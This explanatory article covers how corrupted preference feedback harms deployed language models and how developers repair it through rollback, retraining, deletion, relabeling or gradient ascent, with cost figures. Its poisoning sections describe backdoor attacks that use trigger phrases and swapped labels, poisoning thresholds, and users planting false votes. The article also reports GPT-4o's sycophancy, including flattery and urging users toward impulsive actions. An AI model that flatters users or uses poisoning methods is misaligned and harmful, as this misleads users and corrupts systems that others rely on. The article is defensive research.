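# Repairing a deployed model after discovering corrupted feedback data

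## How does feedback shape a model, and how does it become corrupted?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to write by predicting text. They then learn which answers people want from feedback, which consists of judgments by paid raters, users or other models about which of two answers is better. Sometimes a developer discovers only after release that part of this feedback was wrong. Raters may have been careless or biased, a script may have garbled their scores, or someone may have planted false judgments on purpose. By then the model has already learned from the errors, so correcting the data does not by itself fix it. The developer can go back to a version of the model from before the errors and train again, retrain after deleting the bad examples or correcting their labels, or train the existing model further in the opposite direction. How well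 each repair works depends partly on how the feedback was used in training and what kind of error it contained.

### One preference pair, two routes

The basic unit of feedback is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Suppose a user writes that they are fairly sure Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks how many people live there. One answer points out that the capital is Canberra and gives the population of both cities. The other agrees that Sydney is the capital and gives its population. A rater picks the Canberra answer.

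Before using the pair, the developer has usually trained the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, to distinguish it from a second model that only scores them.

That second model belongs to the older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages: SFT, collecting preference pairs, training a reward model on them, and optimizing the policy against the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). No rater supplies that number. The reward model has to infer it from the pairs, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

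P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and P the probability that a rater prefers y⁺. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If both answers have the same score, P is 50%. If the Canberra answer scores 2 points higher, P is about 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over all pairs. Canberra's 2-point lead gives a loss of 0.13 for this pair. If the labels were swapped, the same scores would give a loss of 2.13, and training would raise the Sydney answer's score and lower the Canberra answer's.

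In the last stage the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets the price of drifting apart. The rater's verdict on Sydney and Canberra now acts only through the scores, and it acts on answers that no rater ever saw.

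Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximizes the objective above is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so Z(x) cancels when this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is the DPO loss:

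L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The term β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under π₀. Each pair therefore acts directly on the policy, raising the probability of the Canberra answer relative to that of the Sydney one.

The policy's relative preference for the chosen answer can grow without the policy becoming likely to write that answer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models were trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were planted. They ranked the planted answer first in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

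### Five kinds of corruption

Corrupted feedback means preference labels or reward signals that misstate what the developer wants, by accident or by attack. The main kinds, with an example of each:

- Random label errors: a user in a hurry clicks on the Sydney answer without reading either.
- Systematic rater bias: raters tend to choose whichever answer agrees with the user, true or not.
- A software error in the scores: a script reads a rating of 1 as a 10, and the worst answer becomes the chosen one.
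- A reward signal with too much weight: the developer counts users' thumbs-up so heavily that flattery outscores accuracy.
- Planted pairs: an attacker adds a secret phrase to prompts about crime and labels the harmful answers as chosen.

Random errors are to be expected in feedback from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, which makes careful judgments hard to tell from careless ones.

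Software errors can corrupt preference data because many data sets start as scores and are later converted into pairs. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for UltraFeedback, a public data set that itself turned out to contain a scoring error. The answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and a random answer from the rest becomes the rejected one. A single wrongly high score can therefore make a bad answer the chosen one.

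Giving one signal too much weight can also distort training, even if every label accurately records what a user liked. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for why its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

An ordinary user can plant preference pairs through prompts and votes, without breaking into a system or working as a rater. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Hypnosis*. They told the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvoted the false statement when it came up.

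Random errors do the least harm per mislabeled pair. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer. They proved that swapping one label shifts the gradient, which determines the direction of each training update, by a fixed vector. That vector is β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy's current parameters, so the shifts from many swaps add together. Yang and colleagues were studying attacks, but their result also suggests why random errors are less dangerous. A hundred equal shifts in unrelated directions typically sum to about ten times the length of one, while a hundred in the same direction sum to a hundred times that length. This is only a guide, because in a full language model the shift from each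 swap changes during training.

Random swaps only partly cancel out, because they also weaken the true preference. If raters prefer the Canberra answer 90% of the time and a random 10% of labels are swapped, the recorded preference falls to 82%. The Canberra answer still ranks first, by a smaller margin, and more data of the same quality will confirm that ranking. But if the raters lean toward the Sydney answer, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

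### How little planted data is enough

Most measurements concern backdoors, planted behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers typically take Anthropic's public harmlessness data (about 42,500 pairs), append a trigger phrase to some of the prompts, swap the labels on those pairs, and test whether the trained model gives harmful answers when the phrase appears.

In the best-known comparison, which dates from June 2024, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported that poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, roughly 212, could be enough for DPO in models with 7 billion parameters, against at least 4% for PPO-based training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because to reach 0.5% the attackers first trained a model on the clean data and then swapped the labels of the pairs with the largest implicit reward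 gap. DPO weights each pair by how strongly the policy's implicit rewards conflict with its label, so these swaps have the most influence on training. On Llama 2, after five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected pairs, compared with 3.43 with 4% random pairs and 2.26 with 0.5% random pairs.

Accidental corruption is not selective in this way, so the figures for randomly chosen pairs are the better guide to it. Even those figures assume that all the bad pairs share a trigger. Without a shared trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to swap 25% of the pairs, again carefully selected, to match the effect of swapping 50% at random.

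The PPO figure comes from the 2023 experiments of Rando and Tramèr, who put their own threshold at about 5%. That threshold fell to 3% when they ran PPO for two passes or planted pairs about a single topic, murder. Far fewer planted pairs were enough to corrupt the reward model. With 0.5% planted pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the safe answer first in 42.5% of triggered test cases, down from 73%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%.

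Newer estimates of the share of planted pairs needed to corrupt a model are lower for DPO and, if anything, higher for PPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, swapped randomly chosen pairs and counted how often a triggered request got a harmful answer. On Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, DPO reached 92.8% with 1.5% planted pairs and 100% with 2%. With PPO, 5% planted pairs had almost no effect alone, but they worked in larger models when the SFT data also contained planted examples. DPO therefore looks easier to corrupt than PPO, but with random pairs the contrast is more like 2% against more than 5%. The 2024 study scored harmfulness instead of counting successes, which may explain part of the drop in the DPO estimate.

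No single threshold of corrupted data holds for all models. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs promoted a name such as Tesla or Starbucks. Adding the trigger to a prompt raised the rate of mentions, averaged over four such targets, by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 in another. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

The share of planted data may also be the wrong thing to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Their experiments covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

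Hillel and colleagues saw something similar with user votes. In multiple-choice tests, a hundred planted examples among 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose a false financial headline from 34% to 73%. When the model answered freely, false facts mostly did not appear, but insecure code appeared in 60% of solutions after 200 planted examples in 2,000.

Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, concluded that under PPO the share of bad pairs matters more than the count. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues derived bounds on the number of pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen policy. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set. Whether share or count matters more for preference data is still an open question, so a developer should probably not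 rely on a large clean data set to offset a few hundred consistent bad pairs.

### How training amplifies a bias toward agreement

Rater bias can corrupt feedback without an attacker, and training can make the bias worse than it was in the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formal two-step account of this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false.

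The first step is from the raters' labels to the learned reward. When a prompt contains a false belief, an answer can agree with the belief or correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can shift the reward between the two groups. For each such pair, P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and log[P/(1 − P)] is the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when the average log-odds over these pairs is positive. This average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative and the reward favors correction. If the formula fits only roughly, the result still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the error of fit.

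The second step runs from reward to policy. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, as in the derivation of DPO. It follows that the change in the rate of agreement equals

Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and the covariance, taken over the original policy's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this β.) Under weak optimization the sign depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can decide it.

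Suppose the original policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, and all agreeing answers get the same reward, as do all disagreeing answers. The reward gap between the two groups is only 0.2. With β at 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the ideal policy agrees 76% of the time. If the original policy never agreed, the ideal policy wouldn't either, because the factor multiplies the original odds.

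Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. The average reward favored agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and correction on the rest. They then had a policy write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no real training run has, but this test supports the direction of the effect.

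The reason raters lean toward agreement is less certain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Most of the poisoning experiments above used Anthropic's harmlessness data, which came from raters who did both.

### Where corruption sits after training

The bad pairs remain in the data set, and the next model will train on them too unless someone removes or corrects them. In RLHF, the reward model can also be corrupted, and tests of the policy may miss this. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model was badly corrupted when 0.5% of the pairs were planted, but the backdoor did not appear in the policy until about 5% were. A developer who uses that reward model to train a successor also keeps the fault. DPO produces no separate reward model to check.

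Deleting corrupted feedback data does not change the policy's parameters, which carry the corruption. It is hard to tell whether a fault that has stopped showing is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training almost eliminated the effect of a backdoor planted during the SFT stage. They concluded that the backdoor was dormant, because poisoned preference training at the same point made it succeed. But those successful runs had no clean preference training beforehand. When the researchers added a clean DPO stage first, a poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, survived into the PPO stage.

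Text that the policy wrote can also be corrupted. Developers use models' answers as SFT examples and as candidates in new preference pairs, so a faulty policy's answer can enter a later data set without being mislabeled. A search for wrong labels in the original feedback would not find that answer.

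## What does each of the four repairs do?

Correcting the data does not change the deployed model, so a developer has to train that model further or replace it with a newly trained one. The four repairs differ in where training starts and in what happens to the bad pairs.

### The four repairs

In full retraining, the developer returns to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before training on the corrupted feedback and trains again on corrected data. For example, if a script garbled the scores in a known batch, the developer recomputes the scores, rebuilds the pairs and repeats every later stage. RLHF requires training a new reward model and then a new policy, while DPO requires only a new policy.

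Attribution-guided removal suits a developer who can see the fault but does not know which pairs caused it. The developer uses data attribution to estimate how much each pair contributed to the fault, deletes the highest-ranked pairs and retrains on the rest. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri applied this method to OLMo 2 7B, a public model that had started to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked of its 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint reduced the harmful behavior by 63%.

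Relabeling keeps the pair and corrects its label, usually by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, and the developer then retrains the model. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels on the top-ranked pairs instead of deleting them, the reduction was 78%. Relabeling can be useful because a flipped pair still holds information about which answer is better. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses this information during training by reversing the update for pairs that look flipped and treating ambiguous pairs as ties. But swapping a correct label creates a new error, whereas deleting the pair only loses some data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) found that deletion usually worked better with automatic flags, which are often wrong.

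Negative fine-tuning trains the faulty model further, against the corrupted examples. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on those examples. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* combines this kind of repair with attribution. This 2025 method first selects the training data that led to a bad response, then tries to undo their effect on the model without worsening its good responses to other prompts.

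All four repairs depend on the identified fraction, which is the share of corrupted examples that the developer has found. This includes full retraining, because "corrected data" can still contain unnoticed errors.

### Two standards of success

One way to judge a repair is to ask whether the result matches a model that never saw the corrupted data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal. Let D be the training data and F the examples to remove. A repair succeeds by this standard if

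Dist( repaired model, model trained on D without F ) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance and Dist measures how far apart the two are. Strictly, Dist compares two probability distributions over models, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give slightly different results. The comparison can be between parameters or between answers to a set of prompts.

The other standard is whether the model behaves as the developer wants. For image classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures accuracy on the kinds of input that the corruption affected and accuracy on everything else. For a flattering chatbot, the equivalent measurements might be how often it agrees with false beliefs and how good its ordinary answers are.

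A model can pass the behavioral test without matching the retrained one. A chatbot trained to contradict every user would never agree with a false belief, but training on clean feedback would not have produced it. Yoon and colleagues point out that gradient ascent gives no general guarantee of a match. They also cite experiments in which a little more training, or just storing the parameters at lower precision, restored information that a model seemed to have lost.

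The reverse can happen too, because training on the remaining data may produce the same fault. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behavior that those examples represent. Suppose a developer lists 50 flattering pairs, but thousands like them remain in the data. Perfectly untraining the 50 would probably leave the model about as flattering as before. The two goals coincide if the list contains every example of the behavior. Goel and colleagues argue that when the list is incomplete, retraining without the listed examples is no longer a gold standard, because the examples left in the data continue to do harm.

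A model can also learn something useful from corrupted data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned mathematics partly from worked solutions used without permission. To match a model that was never trained on those solutions, it would have to lose whatever ability it gained from them. That loss may be right when the owner of the data has a claim to its removal, but a developer repairing biased ratings has no such reason to give up the ability.

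Behavior is therefore the better standard for corrupted feedback. The matching standard comes largely from privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted even when it is accurate. Matching is still a useful check, because behavioral tests cover only the faults that someone thought to look for.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one 100 times, and with correct labels the honest answer would win 80 to 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of wins, which here is ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If rater bias flips 30 of the honest wins, the record becomes 50 to 50, the gap falls to 0, and the reward model scores the two answers equally.

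If the developer finds all 30 flipped pairs and relabels them, the record returns to 80 to 20 and the gap returns to 1.39. If the developer deletes them instead, the record is 50 to 20 and the gap is 0.92, so the reward model predicts that the honest answer wins 71% of the time rather than 80%.

Deletion falls short because every deleted pair was really an honest win, so it discards 30 of the 80 honest wins and none of the 20 flattering ones. The same effect occurs in medical studies that sample patients and healthy people at different rates. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that keeping two outcomes at rates p₁ and p₀ shifts the log-odds by ln(p₁/p₀). Here p₁ is 50/80 and p₀ is 1, so the log-odds shift by ln 0.625 = −0.47, from 1.39 to 0.92.

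Each of these repairs therefore meets one standard and fails the other. Deletion produces a gap of 0.92, exactly what a model would learn if it had never seen the 30 pairs, so it passes the matching test but leaves the model less honest than the developer wants. Relabeling produces the gap the developer wants but fails the matching test.

Suppose the developer finds only 15 of the 30 flipped pairs. Deleting them leaves the honest answer ahead 50 to 35, a gap of 0.36, and relabeling them leaves it ahead 65 to 35, a gap of 0.62. Relabeling widens the gap more per pair because it takes a win from the flattering answer and adds one to the honest answer. In this example, relabeling 22 of the flipped pairs (a gap of 0.94) would widen it slightly more than deleting all 30.

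Random errors behave differently. If careless raters flip 30% of the labels on each side, 24 honest wins become flattering ones and 6 flattering wins become honest ones. There are 30 errors, as before, but the record is now 62 to 38 and the gap is 0.49. *ROPO* (2024) gives the general rule for DPO. If the true probability of preferring an answer is P and a random share η of the labels is flipped, the best-fitting policy prefers that answer with probability P + (1 − 2P)η, which is 0.62 when P is 0.8 and η is 0.3. The honest answer stays ahead as long as η is below one half.

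Deleting the randomly flipped pairs leaves 56 to 14, which is again 4 to 1, so the gap returns to 1.39. The deletion removes 30% of the true wins on each side, so it shifts the gap by ln(0.7/0.7) = 0. Deletion therefore leaves no bias when the errors were random and the developer finds them all, but it does leave a bias when the corruption was selective, as rater bias and planted pairs usually are.

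| Repair | 30 honest wins flipped: record (gap) | 30% of each side flipped: record (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50–50 (0) | 62–38 (0.49) |
| Delete all flipped pairs | 50–20 (0.92) | 56–14 (1.39) |
| Relabel all flipped pairs | 80–20 (1.39) | 80–20 (1.39) |
| Delete half of them | 50–35 (0.36) | 59–26 (0.82) |
| Relabel half of them | 65–35 (0.62) | 71–29 (0.90) |

In the example, randomly flipping 22% of the labels would halve the gap. Experiments on real reward models show a similar effect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's preference data, and the average gap halved at 16% in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion. Swapping only the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. These swaps differ from a bias toward flattery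 because they depend on how close the comparison was, not on which kind of answer won, but they confirm that the number of errors is a poor guide to the damage.

### Negative fine-tuning in the same example

Now suppose the developer keeps the faulty reward model, with its gap of 0, and applies gradient ascent to the 30 flipped pairs alone. Each of them records a win for the flattering answer. If g is the gap in favor of honesty, the loss on such a pair is −log σ(−g), and its slope is σ(g). With a step size of 0.01, one step on all 30 pairs changes the gap by

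0.01 × 30 × σ(g) = 0.3 σ(g)

The first step adds 0.15, because σ(0) is one half, and each later step adds more, because σ(g) grows with g. The gap reaches 0.67 after four steps and 1.30 after seven, and the eighth step takes it past 1.39 to 1.54. After 20 steps the gap is 4.9, and the reward model predicts that the honest answer wins more than 99% of the time.

In ordinary training, the 20 genuine wins for flattery would stop this growth. They lower the gap while the 80 honest wins raise it, and the two effects balance at 1.39. The 30 flipped pairs contain nothing that lowers the gap, so the developer has to decide when to stop, and outside an invented example nobody knows that the right gap is 1.39. Mixing in correct data can add examples that lower the gap, and other loss functions weaken the upward push as the gap grows.

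Finding half of the flipped pairs limits how far deletion or relabeling can go, but it only slows gradient ascent. With 15 of the pairs, each step is half as large at any given gap, so the gap passes 1.39 on the fifteenth step instead of the eighth. The developer can still reach the right gap from a partial list, but can also overshoot it just as easily.

### What the example omits

The example reduces the reward model to a single number. A real one uses the same millions or billions of parameters for all its judgments, so a push against 30 pairs also changes the scores of unrelated answers. A gap of 4.9 might be harmless if it affected only this comparison, but in a language model the same push could damage answers that were fine.

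The example also treats all 100 comparisons as interchangeable. Relabeling any 30 of the 50 recorded wins for flattery would restore the count of 80 to 20, even if some of those 30 were genuine. In real data the pairs have different prompts, and each wrong swap teaches the model a false preference for that pair's prompt.

Models also generalize between prompts, so they can learn a behavior from the remaining data even after the developer deletes its most obvious examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered the SFT data of OLMo models for broad habits such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue. Retraining on the filtered data often had very little effect, although you would expect a clear change from simply counting examples.

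Finally, users talk to the policy and never see the reward. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the policy's odds of an honest answer by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the original policy. If the original policy is honest half the time and β is 1, the gap of 0.92 left by deletion makes it honest 71% of the time, against 80% for the correct gap. With β at 0.1, either gap makes it honest more than 99.9% of the time, and even the gap of 0.36 from a half-finished deletion gives 97%. A gap of 0 leaves it at 50% for any β. When optimization is strong (small β), getting the sign of the gap right could therefore matter more than restoring its full size. But this holds only if all honest answers have one score and all flattering answers another, since otherwise a few extreme scores can decide the outcome.

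## How far back must a developer go, and what does it cost?

Before starting any of the four repairs, a developer can stop a fault from reaching users by putting an earlier version of the model back into service. This rollback needs no training. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each update by applying supervised fine-tuning to a pretrained model, followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memory, and used fresher data.

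The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paid users later that day, Fortune reported.

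OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has not published its reward formula, but invented numbers show how a change of weights can do this. Say the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the votes score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the votes get a share w of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

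(1 − w) · 1 − w · 2 = 1 − 3w

The honest answer leads by 0.4 when w is 0.2 but trails by 0.2 when w is 0.4, so the preferred answer changes even though every vote stays the same.

The remedy for a developer in this position is to give the votes less weight and train the policy again. There is no set of false labels to delete, and OpenAI still considers the votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It may also be unclear which change to undo. Three suspect changes can be kept or undone in eight ways, and testing each combination takes a training run.

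OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the fault for two reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also liked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback used to train the update, so the test was a poor check on this fault. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

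### When a rollback is enough

A rollback is enough if the fault came with the latest update, the developer kept the old version, and users can do without the update's improvements. GPT-4o only partly met these conditions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the restored version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included that one. But the March version was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, so OpenAI did not want to go back further.

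The rollback therefore removed the worst of the problem but left a milder form in the deployed model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, a fault that takes a few months to notice can easily have been introduced two releases earlier.

The larger correction came from training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. The card also says system prompts are easy to change but have a more limited effect than further training,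 so the Sunday-night prompt change could not have replaced a repair.

### The restart points

If a rollback is not enough, the developer has to choose a stage from which to retrain. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so a developer who repeats one stage has to repeat all the later ones too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the sequence for OLMo 2 1B, a small public model. SFT starts from the model produced by mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. DPO starts from the final SFT model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning follow.

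The developer also needs a checkpoint from the right moment. If training will resume in the middle of a run, the checkpoint should include the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. At the boundary between two stages, the parameters alone are usually enough.

The restart points, from cheapest to most expensive, remove different kinds of corruption.

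Rolling back to the previous release removes everything that came with the latest update, including faults that nobody has diagnosed. It leaves older faults in place and does not correct the data or the reward weights for the next update.

**Retraining only the policy** means keeping the reward model, returning the policy to its state before reinforcement learning, and repeating that stage. This is suitable when a reward signal had too much weight, as in the GPT-4o case, or when the code that combines the scores had a bug. It does not help if false labels have corrupted the reward model.

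Retraining the reward model and the policy on corrected pairs deals with whatever random label errors, rater bias, garbled scores and planted pairs the developer has found. The equivalent for DPO is to rerun it from the SFT checkpoint.

The developer has to go back to the model as it was before SFT if the example answers are also suspect. A faulty earlier model may have written some of them, or an attacker may have planted them, as in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues.

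**Pretraining.** Preference labels are not normally part of pretraining data, so corrupted feedback alone should rarely require a developer to repeat pretraining. It could become necessary if the pretraining text included answers from a faulty model or documents that an attacker planted.

### What retraining costs

The most detailed public figures are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used in every stage. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and comes in two versions. Instruct answers directly, and Think first writes out long reasoning. DPO took 775 GPU-hours for Instruct and 661 for Think. Pretraining took 1,050,287, more than a thousand times as much.

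*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) priced computing time at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the DPO run for Instruct cost about $1,550 and pretraining cost about $2.1 million.

A repair that restarts at DPO costs more than the DPO run alone, because the developer must also repeat the reinforcement learning that follows. The next table shows the total cost of the final runs a developer would have to repeat from each restart point, based on the GPU-hours reported by Morrison and colleagues and the same $2 rate.

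| Restart point | Stages to repeat | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | None | 0 | 0 |
| Policy only | Reinforcement learning | 5,706 hours ($11,000) | 95,900 hours ($192,000) |
| Preference pairs | DPO and reinforcement learning | 6,481 hours ($13,000) | 96,561 hours ($193,000) |
| SFT | SFT and everything after it | 7,128 hours ($14,000) | 114,631 hours ($229,000) |
| Pretraining | Everything | 1.13 million hours ($2.3 million) | 1.22 million hours ($2.4 million) |

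Instruct also builds on the SFT stage of Think, so if the fault were in that stage, repairing Instruct would take about 18,000 more GPU-hours. The table has no row for retraining a reward model because Olmo 3 trains on its preference pairs with DPO, and its reinforcement learning relies largely on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a math problem.

Once the developer has to repeat reinforcement learning, going back a little further to correct the preference pairs adds very little computing time, about 14% for Instruct and less than 1% for Think. Saving that time is little reason to keep a doubtful set of pairs. Computing time increases greatly only if the developer has to go back to pretraining.

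Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model being trained has to write new answers throughout training. The reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writing them took 87% of the energy used for Think's DPO and reinforcement learning. The trainer, which updates the parameters, spent about three quarters of the time waiting for these answers.

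Other open models also used far more compute for pretraining than for later training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or about 0.2% as much. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 235,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours for an Italian model, a ratio of 1.7%. For Olmo 3 Think, the ratio is about 9%, even without counting its SFT stage. As developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning, full retraining from the preference stage will probably save a smaller share of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

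Across all the Olmo 3 models, experiments and failed runs took up 97.1% of the computing time for DPO, so the total was about 35 times that of the final runs. A repair can reuse the settings found in those experiments, so its cost should be closer to that of the final run. But if the developer needs a new search of the same size for the corrected data, the DPO stage for Instruct would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $54,000, which is still under 3% of the cost of pretraining. None of these figures includes the cost of finding the bad examples.

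### Costs beyond computing time

GPT-4o's fault was live for about five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Retraining would have taken longer. Ettinger and colleagues report that everything after pretraining took about nine days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. A search for the best DPO settings needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems. If retraining had taken OpenAI nine days from the Sunday when it recognized the fault, users would have had the faulty model for about twelve days. A developer with an acceptable older version should therefore restore it first and retrain afterwards.

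The developer has to test a repaired model as a new model. Some of this work barely depends on the size of the repair, since correcting thirty preference pairs can require the same tests as correcting thirty thousand. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), evaluation took about 29% of the computing time for a large set of DPO experiments. For the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training took 234. For a model with 14 billion parameters, evaluation took 614 GPU-hours and training took 2,809.

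The cost of people's time is harder to estimate. OpenAI's usual checks include safety evaluations, conversations with expert testers and an A/B test. Major launches also involve red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. After the GPT-4o episode, the company added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers. A rollback avoids much of this work because the old version has already been tested and used by the public, though the earlier GPT-4o tests had not measured sycophancy either.

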